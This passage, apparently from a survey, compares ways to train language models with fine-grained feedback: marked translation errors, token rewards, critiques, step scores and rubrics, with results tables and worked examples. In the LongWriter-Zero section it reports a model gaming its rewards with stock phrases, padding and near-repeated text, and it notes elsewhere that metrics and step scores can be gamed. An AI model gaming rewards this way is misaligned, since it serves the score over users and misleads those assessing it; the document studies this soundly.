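Zhang and colleagues' method, Training with Annotations (TWA), trains a translation model directly on text that professionals have already marked under MQM, without a reward model. The data came from the 2020 and 2021 WMT contests and contained about 28,000 English-to-German and 31,000 Chinese-to-English translations. Many systems produced these, with around ten translations of each source text. On average, the marked errors covered 11.0% of the tokens in the German translations and 13.6% in the English ones.

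Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training text, mistakes included. It does so by minimizing a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token. TWA keeps this loss for correct text but uses an unlikelihood loss for a marked error:

loss = −w × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the whole error span, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The severity weight w is 5 for a major error, as in the scoring scheme of Freitag and colleagues. The loss is large when the model is likely to repeat the error and approaches zero as the error becomes unlikely.

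An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why the method treats the span as a unit. The correct translation is "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity", but a system produced "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise". The annotator marks "a story about" and "disguise". The model splits "disguise" into two tokens, "dis" and "guise".

The mistake was starting the word "disguise". After "a blessing in dis", "guise" is the sensible continuation, and a model that learned to avoid it would be worse at finishing the word when "disguise" is right. The same applies to "a" and "about" in the other span, which are harmless words in themselves.

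Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.3 and then "guise" a probability of 0.99. The span's probability is 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297. If the error is major, the loss is −5 × ln(1 − 0.297), or about 1.76. Reducing the probability of "dis" to 0.05 lowers the loss to about 0.25, even if "guise" stays at 0.99.

Penalizing each token separately would put most of the penalty on the wrong token. Before weighting, the loss would be −ln(1 − 0.3) = 0.36 for "dis", where the error lies, and −ln(1 − 0.99) = 4.61 for "guise". The span loss instead pushes down each token's raw score in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. That is 0.7 for "dis" and 0.01 for "guise", so training pushes "dis" down 70 times as hard, without anyone having to write a rule about which part of a marked phrase is at fault.

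TWA also ignores correct text that comes after the first error. In the example, it trains on "Give me" as usual but skips "a blessing in", although those words are correct. They follow "a story about", which the model should rarely write after training, so learning how to continue from there is of little use and may add noise. TWA still penalizes later errors, such as "disguise". The convention in mathematics is also to label steps only up to the first mistake, but that is because the lines after a mistake are hard to label.

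Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. They measured the results with MetricX, an automatic metric on which lower scores are better, and compared them with those from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They used the total MQM penalty to determine which translation in each pair was better.

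| Training on the annotated translations | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| DPO on pairs | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| Fine-tuning on all tokens | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Fine-tuning on tokens outside errors | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| The same, with the span loss on errors | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Full TWA, which also skips correct text after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

For German, full TWA clearly beats the alternatives, but more than half of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from skipping the text after the first error. A developer could do that knowing only where the first error in each translation is, without severity ratings or a penalty. For Chinese to English, skipping makes almost no difference, and Zhang and colleagues leave open why the two language pairs differ. On that pair, DPO does about as well as TWA on MetricX but much worse on COMET, a second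 automatic metric.

Knowing where an error was helped more than knowing that a translation contained one. In a further test, the researchers added human reference translations to the data and penalized every token of any translation that contained an error. For German, this method scored 3.16, the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, while TWA did better at 2.88. Nearly nine tenths of the average translation was correct, so penalizing every token mostly penalized correct text.

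Fine-tuning only on the references and the translations without marked errors came close to TWA, though. It scored 2.95 for German, and 4.00 compared with TWA's 3.97 for Chinese to English. The detailed marks add little if a developer has plenty of flawless examples. Zhang and colleagues expect such examples to become scarcer as models improve, and note that many systems at WMT 2024 already surpassed the human references.

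The shape of the penalty also matters. When the team minimized log p for marked spans instead of using the unlikelihood loss, the German score worsened from 2.94 to 3.48. This is probably because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so training keeps lowering the probability of errors that the model has already stopped making.

All of these scores come from automatic metrics rather than human raters. MetricX had been fine-tuned on the same MQM annotations, which could favour a model trained on them. TWA also ranked first for German on COMET, which had not been fine-tuned on those annotations.

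### Rewards from predicted errors

Human annotations cover a fixed set of translations, but reinforcement learning produces new translations throughout training. Ramos and colleagues therefore used xCOMET, an automatic metric that predicts error spans and their severity, and converted its predictions into a reward for each token. Their preferred scale gives 8 to a token outside any error, and 4, 2 and 1 to tokens in minor, major and critical errors respectively.

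If xCOMET marks the same two errors in the example sentence and grades both as major, the two methods treat the sentence as follows.

| Text | Training with Annotations | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Give me | Make each token more likely | 8 for each token |
| a story about | Make the phrase less likely | 2 for each token |
| a blessing in | Ignore | 8 for each token |
| disguise | Make the word less likely, mainly through "dis" | 2 for "dis" and 2 for "guise" |

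Every reward on this scale is positive, but PPO compares each reward with what the model was expected to earn, so a 2 works as a penalty when an 8 was likely. The method doesn't distinguish between "dis" and "guise". It rewards the correct words after the first error, and there is more reason to do that here than in TWA, because the model wrote this sentence itself and still makes such mistakes. The sentences in TWA's training data came from other systems.

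Ramos and colleagues also ran a fair test of whether the location of errors matters. In one version of the training, they averaged the severity values from xCOMET's marks into a single reward for the translation. In the other, they gave each token its own reward. They tried both versions on three models that they had first fine-tuned on ordinary translations: NLLB and Tower, which are built for translation, and Gemma, a general language model. The table gives scores on the WMT 2024 English-to-German test, measured with a newer version of COMET, where higher is better.

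| Model | Fine-tuning only | One reward per translation | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 65.20 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| Tower | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| Gemma | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Token rewards came first on all six automatic metrics in this test. They also beat a single reward based on xCOMET's overall score, which for Tower reached 72.73. Results on older test sets were more mixed. For English to French, a metric that counts shared character sequences fell from 67.6 after fine-tuning to 60.1 with token rewards, while the metrics based on neural networks rose.

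Human ratings matter more here, because a model can learn to score well on a metric without translating better, and several of the metrics were closely related to the one that supplied the rewards. Two professional translators scored 200 translations by NLLB from 0 to 100. One gave token rewards 66.9 and single rewards 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6, so locating the errors made no clear difference. In a second evaluation, of Tower on the WMT 2024 test, token rewards scored 82.6, 2.3 points ahead, with a larger lead on longer texts. This fits the argument about credit, because a single score narrows down where an error is much less in a long sentence than in a short one.

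The evidence for TWA and for the xCOMET rewards comes only from translation, where a source text determines much of what the output should contain. *PAMT* (2026), a more recent translation method, trains models that reason before they translate. It rewards each reasoning step by how much the step raises the probability of a reference translation, so the rewards are local but depend on something close to an answer key in addition to the source.

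### Critiques as rewards

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the approach beyond translation in *Text2Grad*. They start from written criticism, which people give more readily than marked spans, and tie each point to a passage.

GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a critique and lists good and poor passages that the critique supports. A smaller model learns to produce the same critique and lists for new answers. Each token in a good passage earns +1, each token in a poor passage earns −1 and every other token earns 0. PPO uses these rewards to adjust the model being trained. In one example, a program has to check whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in one order or the other. The critique explains that the code never tries the two combinations, and the penalty falls on the lines that check each string separately.

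A critique can be only loosely related to the passages listed with it. In the researchers' own example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The poor passages listed with it are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which is the missing information.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, on programming and on open-ended questions. They compared it with PPO using a single reward for each answer, and with a version in which GPT-4o listed passages without reasoning or writing a critique first.

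| Test | Single reward | Passages without critique | Full Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overlap with a human summary (0 to 1) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming, average share of tasks solved | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| AlpacaEval, preference rate on general instructions | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| MT-Bench, conversation quality (1 to 10) | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

The full method did best on every test, including general instructions, the test closest to everyday assistant work. But the version without critiques did worse than a single reward on programming and on AlpacaEval. Knowing where a fault is helps only if the marks are good, and GPT-4o marked faults better when it had to explain them first. Increasing the share of labelled tokens in each summary from about 30% to about 70% lowered the overlap score to 0.196, roughly the level of plain fine-tuning. Many of the extra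 labels fell on function words that had no bearing on quality.

The marks don't have to be complete. On open-ended questions, the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and training still improved the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that false marks do more harm than missed errors, because they push the model in the wrong direction rather than just wasting a chance to learn.

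### Human marks on assistant answers

GPT-4o supplied the marks in the main Text2Grad experiments. CH-Wang and colleagues instead used marks from people to guide the revision of assistant-style answers. Annotators read answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to demanding questions about a supplied document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy". On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

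The same model then rewrote the answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. Each new version formed a training pair with the one before it, with the newer version as the better answer. The 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs, each differing by a single repair. The researchers trained several copies of the model on different kinds of pairs, and human judges compared their answers to 40 new questions. The table gives Elo ratings, which summarize these head-to-head comparisons.

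| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Original answer and a repair of its first disliked passage | 1525 |
| Original answer and its full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next repair | 1634 |

Pairs built from marks did much better than ordinary preferences and took annotators 9% more time. Because the sample was small, the true gap between the top method and ordinary preferences could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The step-by-step pairs had no statistically significant lead over the full rewrites. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model what to fix, so that it can write a better answer than it otherwise would, and training on one repair at a time seems to add little more.

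People also point out faults without being asked. For *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) collected more than 125,000 working sessions between software engineers and a coding agent. A language model labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, neutral or negative about the agent's previous work. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request. Everyday feedback is therefore closer to error marking than to balanced grading.

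Here a span is everything the agent did in response to one request, so it is far coarser than a marked phrase. The team's method, Span-KTO, makes spans that drew approval more likely and those that drew complaints less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, an agent trained this way solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same sessions. On an internal test, the share rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

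Leaving out the criticized work made the model worse. Its average performance on three software tests was 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% when the team dropped every negative span. But in translation, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out marked errors helped a little. The size of the spans probably explains the difference, because a marked phrase in a translation is mostly error, while an hour of rejected programming contains a lot of sound code.

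### Finding the fault without an annotator

Several methods from 2026 try to locate faults automatically. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the language model Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each doubtful claim, and other probes reward it for good retractions or corrections.

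The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from fixing false claims, and 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the text that followed. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the probes running after training. The probes learned from another model that checked claims by searching the web, so the method suits facts better than matters of judgement.

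Other researchers infer an error's location from how feedback changes the model's predictions. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message or a judge's comments, and recalculate the probability of each token. They then train the model to make the same predictions without the feedback. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* uses a similar comparison to decide which tokens each reward should apply to. In a failed database query, for example, it mainly penalizes the column names, because their probabilities change most when the model is given the error message and the correct query.

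Such methods can still assign blame to the wrong place. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) warns that adjusting each token separately can fail to give credit or blame to early decisions, and adds a term for each token's effect on what comes later. This problem could arise with the letter about the frail father. If its second sentence assumes that he will move in, a reader may object only to the seventh, which tells the woman how to overrule her husband. Marking the seventh sentence shows where the harm appears, but the model would also have to learn that the second led to it.

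## The case for judging only the whole answer

A reader can judge the letter about the frail father without working out whether the problem is in its second or seventh sentence. The woman cares whether the letter as a whole helps her decide.

Judging the whole answer also takes less work. A reader can do it without learning an error scheme or deciding where each error begins and ends. Readers still disagree about whole texts, but they have fewer decisions to disagree on.

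Training can then identify which parts of an answer affected its score. Suppose a model writes 100 letters and half of them propose a trial stay. Readers give those letters an average score of 75 out of 100 and the rest an average of 65. The letters differ in many other ways, but those differences tend to average out over enough letters. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the model more likely to propose a trial stay, although no reader scored that sentence separately. The difficulty is that this can take a large number of letters.

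### Recovering step scores from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, judging only the whole answer doesn't take many more examples than process supervision. The paper assumes that each step has a hidden reward and that the developer sees only the total for each answer. Using half the data, the developer fits a scoring rule whose step scores add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. The developer then uses the rule to label every step in the other half. Any training algorithm that needs step rewards can use those labels.

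The danger is that mistakes in the step scores cancel out. A rule might overrate one opening by 0.3 and underrate the ending that usually follows it by 0.3. The totals would still fit, and the mistake would show only when the trained model joined that opening to a different ending. Jia and colleagues prove that such mistakes stay small if many routes lead into and out of each situation in the data, because the errors can't cancel on all of them. Their bound on the error in a model's estimated average reward is, up to a constant,

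H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored answers, |R| is the number of scoring rules considered and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the other terms stay the same, doubling the number of steps means that the same guarantee requires eight times as many scored answers. This growth is much slower than exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that any large gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

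The remaining term, C, measures how well the data cover what the trained model will do. It is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of how often the trained model takes a step to how often that step occurs in the data. Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices, the data come from coin flips and the trained model always chooses yes. If a situation is defined only by the choice's position, such as "the seventh choice", yes occurs there half the time in the data, so C is 2. A complete run of ten yeses occurs only once in 1,024 attempts, but the proof holds even if the data don't cover complete runs.

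This advantage disappears for a language model that writes token by token, because its situation is the entire text so far. Two letters that differ in an early word never reach the same situation again. In the example, the situation at the tenth choice includes the previous nine, so C becomes 1,024 and doubles with each further choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their result to DPO. Their bound is more useful in fields such as robotics, where different movements can lead to the same position. A neural network may treat similar texts alike, which probably helps in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

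### How the signal about early steps fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, groups texts by their content, so that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" count as the same situation. Outcome supervision still runs into trouble on long tasks. A model can recover from a bad early step or make a mistake after a good one, so each later step blurs the difference between the two cases. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to tell a good step from a bad one is at least

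n = (1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

where k is the number of steps still to come, Δ² is the size of the original difference and ε is the accepted error. The required number grows exponentially with k. Turned around, the formula gives a critical horizon of roughly ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η) steps, beyond which n outcomes are too few.

With a million outcomes and a Δ² of 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and about two in the second. Sampling many attempts from the same point also has limited benefit, because the attempts resemble one another. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives no more information than ten independent attempts would.

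Emadi uses this to explain why the second network in PPO, which estimates future reward, often makes nearly the same prediction for every early step: the outcomes contain almost no information that distinguishes those steps. The remedy is to judge some intermediate steps, because the fading starts over at each of these checkpoints. Developers don't have to label every step, but the number of checkpoints must grow almost in proportion to the task's length.

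The analysis assumes that success depends only on the final state, as it does when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Emadi's tests on language models used such problems, at grade-school level. But a reader of the letter sees its second sentence directly, so the eight sentences that follow need not make it harder to judge. The argument applies better to hidden reasoning or an agent's early searches, which a reader of the final report may never see.

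Emadi also points out that a model trained on the sum of its step scores can earn a high reward for proofs that usually fail. If each step in a 100-step proof has a 99% chance of being right, the step scores add up to 99 out of 100 on average, but the chance that the whole proof is valid is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Judging the whole proof avoids this problem.

### Comparing translations with and without marks

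In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) directly tested what is lost when annotators stop marking errors. Professional translators, working without an answer key, assessed news translations from WMT 2023 in three ways. They marked errors under MQM in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or rated which of the two was better without marking errors. The ratings used a five-point scale from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with "about the same" in the middle.

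The study used 377 Chinese-to-English and 104 English-to-German segments. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of translation systems that were close in quality, which made the task harder. The same three translators assessed each document under all three methods. To compare the methods, they reduced every annotation to whether one translation was better or the two were tied. The researchers left out segments rated by one Chinese-to-English annotator who marked far more errors than the others.

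| Method | Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | Krippendorff's alpha, English to German | Ties, Chinese to English | Ties, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| MQM, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Choice of the better translation, no marks | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Agreement was low under every method, but annotators who only chose the better translation agreed at least as well as those using ordinary MQM. Song and colleagues estimate that this simpler method costs about a third less. It also ranked the systems in the same order as MQM in nine of the ten pairs, and the difference in the tenth was not statistically significant. Marking errors therefore seems to add little when the goal is to rank systems.

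Annotators marked errors more consistently when they saw both translations at once. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it identically in only 27% of cases if they saw the translations one at a time, but in 68% if they saw them side by side. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. A developer who trains a model on penalty sums from separate annotations may therefore teach it to prefer one translation over another because an annotator overlooked a shared error in one of them.

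Marking errors while comparing translations gave the highest agreement, especially for German. Song and colleagues suggest that annotators who don't mark errors choose less consistently because they have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. CH-Wang and colleagues' timings suggest that the cost saving may also be smaller outside MQM, where annotators don't have to choose error categories and severities. Another complication is that the translation study's ordinary MQM annotations date from 2023 and its side-by-side ones from 2024.

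### Step scores from whole translations

Judgements of whole texts can also supply the labels for a process reward model. The sampling method from mathematics needs a known answer to check each continuation. In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead scored the continuations with COMETKiwi, an automatic metric that estimates a translation's quality without a reference translation.

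At each point in a translation, their program takes the two most likely next tokens. It completes the translation three times from each token, scores the results and averages the scores for each token. It keeps the token with the higher average and moves on to the next position. One completion from each token forms a training pair, so the two translations share a beginning and differ from a known point onwards. The researchers produced about 8,650 such pairs in six translation directions and used DPO to train a small model on them. The model's reward for a token depends on how much more likely this training made the token.

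On held-out examples, the model trained on pairs picked the better token 66% of the time. A model trained to predict the average scores directly did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The averages often fell between 0.7 and 0.8, which left little difference for a model to learn from. Each average also measured the prospects of the whole translation so far, while a pair isolates the latest choice.

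Jia and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer such relative scores. They prove that a step's advantage, or how much it raises or lowers the expected result, is a valid step reward. Using the expected result itself as the reward can lead to a worse model. In the earlier algebra example, step 3 cut the share of successful continuations from 1 to 0.125, so its advantage is −0.875.

*ReMedy* (2025) found a similar benefit in scoring whole translations. It trained a translation metric on which of two translations was preferred, instead of on absolute human ratings, and the metric outperformed larger ones across 39 language pairs.

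In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a Chinese sentence describes bright billboards with high prices. Although nobody had marked the wrong words as errors, the step scorer gives them lower rewards than the correct ones. For the billboards, "bright" gets 1.28 and "dark" gets −2.3. For the prices, "hefty" gets 0.03 and "bargain" gets −0.95.

However, ordinary preferences between whole translations were much less effective at teaching the model to score tokens. Accuracy fell from 66% to 57% when the pairs did not share a beginning. Whole judgements worked best when the program set up each comparison to test a single choice.

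The step scorer was also weaker at judging whole translations. In an earlier version of the work, Feng and colleagues tested pairs without a shared beginning, and their step scorers chose the better translation 63% and 67% of the time, compared with 72% to 78% for models built to judge whole texts. COMETKiwi supplied the labels for both training and testing, so these figures measure agreement with an automatic metric and don't show whether human translators would choose the same tokens.

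### Learning to check steps from verdicts

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* obtains step labels without sampling continuations. In its method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), a model reads a finished solution and reasons about it in writing. It then labels every step and, after that, judges whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if this verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm gives every token in the response the same credit, so it reinforces the reasoning and step labels that tend to accompany correct verdicts.

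Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score at locating the first error in mathematics from 60.3 to 85.2. TIPS scored 77.7 and training on labels from counted continuations scored 61.7, both starting from another 4-billion-parameter model.

TIPS improved step checking by 13.9 points with written reasoning, but by only 0.7 without it. The technique Feng and colleagues used, which derives step rewards from changes in a model's probabilities, scored only 41.5 on this test when trained on 197,000 solutions labelled right or wrong.

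These problems had checkable answers, and the theory behind TIPS explains why that matters. It gives a lower limit on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are right:

information about steps ≥ difficulty of the verdict − errors in the verdict − uncertainty left by the steps

The first term is how uncertain the verdict is before the model reasons, and the last is how uncertain it remains once someone knows which steps are right. The last term is small in mathematics, because a solution with only valid steps nearly always ends in the right answer. It is large for the letter, because a reader can know that all ten sentences are sound and still not know whether the letter gives good advice.

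The model can also learn to recognize a wrong solution without finding the mistake. This apparently happened when the researchers trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its final verdicts kept improving, but its step labels got better at first and then worse. Results were also uneven on agent tasks with known outcomes. One model's accuracy at finding the first error rose by 17.2 percentage points on a test of general assistant tasks but fell by 3.2 points on questions that require several searches.

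### Long writing without an answer key

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model on open-ended writing using only rewards for the whole text. They started with Qwen2.5-32B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and gave it writing requests from real users. Three rewards counted equally:

- The length reward is 1 if the text falls within a suitable range and lower otherwise. For a 3,000-word essay the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so 1,350 words earn 0.5.
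- The writing reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences between whole texts.
- The format reward checks that the model plans first and then gives its answer, and it penalizes repetition.

None of these rewards was based on individual steps of the plan. The researchers tested versions with and without planning, and one with extra pretraining on books, reports and papers. They also trained a version to imitate example texts.

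| Training | WritingBench (1 to 10) | Arena-Write (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| Whole-text rewards, no planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| Whole-text rewards, with planning | 8.12 | 1221 |
| The same, with extra pretraining | 8.69 | 1447 |

Planning greatly improved the results on Arena-Write, which compares a model's texts with those of six others. The model apparently learned to plan usefully even though its rewards depended on the finished text. But planning made little difference on WritingBench, where a separate model scores each text against criteria for the request. The Arena-Write gain could have been inflated, because the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model the researchers had adapted to supply the writing reward. In separate comparisons, GPT-4.1 and three human annotators also preferred the final model to strong competitors. The study shows that whole-text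 rewards can improve long writing, but not that they work better than marked errors or step scores, because it trained no version on either.

The model also learned to exploit the rewards. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", added impressive but unnecessary words, and repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length. Stronger checks for repetition reduced but did not eliminate these habits. A reader could have underlined a repeated passage, but a reward for the whole text could still rise if the extra length raised the score more than the repetition lowered it. The writing reward was also not designed to check detailed facts, so a fluent text could score well despite a false claim.

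## The case for criteria written for each task

A translation agency can train its annotators once and use the same MQM error categories on every job. An AI assistant may have to write the letter about the frail father, solve a chemistry problem, and search the web for the name of a rally driver. A list of error types that covered all of these tasks in detail would be too long to use, and a short one would miss much of what matters in each. The alternative is to write down for each request what a good answer needs, and judge the answer against that.

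MQM is already partly tailored to each job, since its designers expected users to pick the error types that suit the job's specification. Criteria written for each request can also partly replace the source text that a translation is checked against. For example, the criterion "the letter addresses the husband's objection" catches an omission, which a reviewer couldn't underline because the text is missing.

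Researchers call such a list a rubric, a term from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that evaluators can check separately and reproducibly. Some rubrics apply to the finished answer and others to each step.

### From a rubric to a reward

In the usual method, a language model acting as judge decides whether each criterion holds for an answer, and a program combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers both desirable features, which have positive weights, and faults, which have negative ones:

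reward = (weights of desirable features present + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights

The formula adds up the weights without their minus signs, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the letter, applied to a version that proposes a trial stay but tells the woman to overrule her husband.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
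| Addresses the husband's objection | +5 | No | 0 |
| Considers how much care the father needs | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Proposes a way to try out the arrangement | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions an alternative, such as a nearby care home | +2 | No | 0 |
| Tells the woman to overrule her husband | −4 | Yes | 0 |
| Misstates a pension rule | −2 | No | 2 |

The letter gets 9 of 20 points, a reward of 0.45. If the model replaces the advice to overrule the husband with a discussion of his objection, the letter gains 9 points and the reward rises to 0.9. An empty page would get 0.3 for avoiding both faults. This baseline does no harm when the training algorithm compares answers to the same request, because every answer starts from it.

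In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubric rewards on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the pitfall.

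These weights are much closer together than the severity weights in translation. An essential criterion counts about 3.3 times as much as an optional one, while a major translation error usually counts five times as much as a minor one, and in MQM 2.0 a critical error counts 25 times as much as a minor one. A rubric's author also sets the weights before seeing any answer, whereas a translation annotator grades each error after seeing it. An answer that fails a criterion loses that criterion's weight only once, however badly it fails.

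One of the medical questions, for example, asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can do harm. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

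Suppose an answer does the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780 units. It fails the criterion on safe dosing (1.0), the one on explaining the smaller dose (0.7) and the pitfall about overcorrection (0.9). If it meets the other four, it still scores 2.7 out of 5.3, or 0.51. Many translation buyers would reject a whole leaflet for a mistake like that. In training, the answer would score below any safe answer in its group. But if every answer in the group recommended 780 units, the algorithm would reinforce the one that explained the calculation best.

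Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving the weighting to the judge, which reads the rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than fixed weights, which suggests that a rubric can usefully guide an overall judgement even when nobody adds up its parts.

### Results on HealthBench

HealthBench is a test of medical advice with 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it, nearly ten per conversation, and a language model checks each answer against them. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric versions below, the judge saw the rubric and gave a single score.

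| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer improved on the judge's score alone by 8.1 points, so spelling out the criteria helped even when the judge had no new information. Adding a reference answer gained another 3.9 points and brought the model's rubrics about level with the physicians'. That is encouraging for developers who can't afford to have experts write criteria for every request. But a reference answer is close to an answer key, and most people who ask for advice don't supply one.

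HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics. The method's relative gain over training on the judge's score alone was up to 31% on HealthBench, but 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

The researchers also tested a fixed list by giving every question the same generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. This did worse than rubrics written for each question, which they attribute to requirements and common mistakes that a generic list misses. The result supports the case for task-specific criteria, but the list was a poor stand-in for a professional error scheme. It had no detailed definitions, weighted all its criteria equally, and contained none of the information that the other rubrics took from reference answers.

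The exact weights seem to matter less than the range of criteria. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics scored 37.2%. The score was the same without the pitfalls, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls added nothing because language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. Annotators who mark errors don't have to predict them.

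### Choosing criteria for each step

All these rubrics judge finished answers. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied criteria to steps. They trained agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. At each step, the agent reasons, writes a search query and receives documents. The final answer is easy to check, but there is no correct query to compare the agent's query with.

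Principle Process Reward (PPR) gives a reward model a set of general principles. The main ones cover whether the agent takes the right information from the documents, writes a suitable query and correctly decides whether to search. For each step, the reward model picks the principles that apply, explains its assessment and gives a score such as 4 out of 6.

The researchers found that simply combining step scores with a reward for the final answer made training unstable. An agent can earn good step scores without getting any better at answering the question. PPR therefore calculates the reward for each step as

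step reward = step score + outcome − 1

where the step score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A perfect step earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A worthless step earns 0 or −1. Good steps still do better than bad ones, but no step earns a positive reward when the final answer is wrong.

In one example, the agent was asked whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is a musician from Europe. It searched for "query", received irrelevant pages, including some about Quakers, and still answered correctly with "King Diamond". An outcome reward would count this as a complete success. The reward model gave the search 1 out of 6, so under PPR the step earned only 0.17.

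Xu and colleagues compared PPR with other ways of combining the rewards. The table gives the average share of correct answers on three question-answering tests for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PPR | 49.1% |
| All step scores added to the final reward | 44.6% |
| Step scores scaled so that their sum lies between 0 and 1 | 43.6% |
| Unadjusted step scores | 38.4% |
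| PPR without the principles | 35.5% |

Both the principles and the way of combining rewards made a large difference. Across seven tests, PPR scored 37.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.7% for the best method that rewarded only final answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, at 40.0% to 38.1%. When an ordinary language model scored the steps using the same principles, the larger model got only 34.9%, so poor step scores were worse than none. The researchers think this was partly because the ordinary model often failed to return a valid score.

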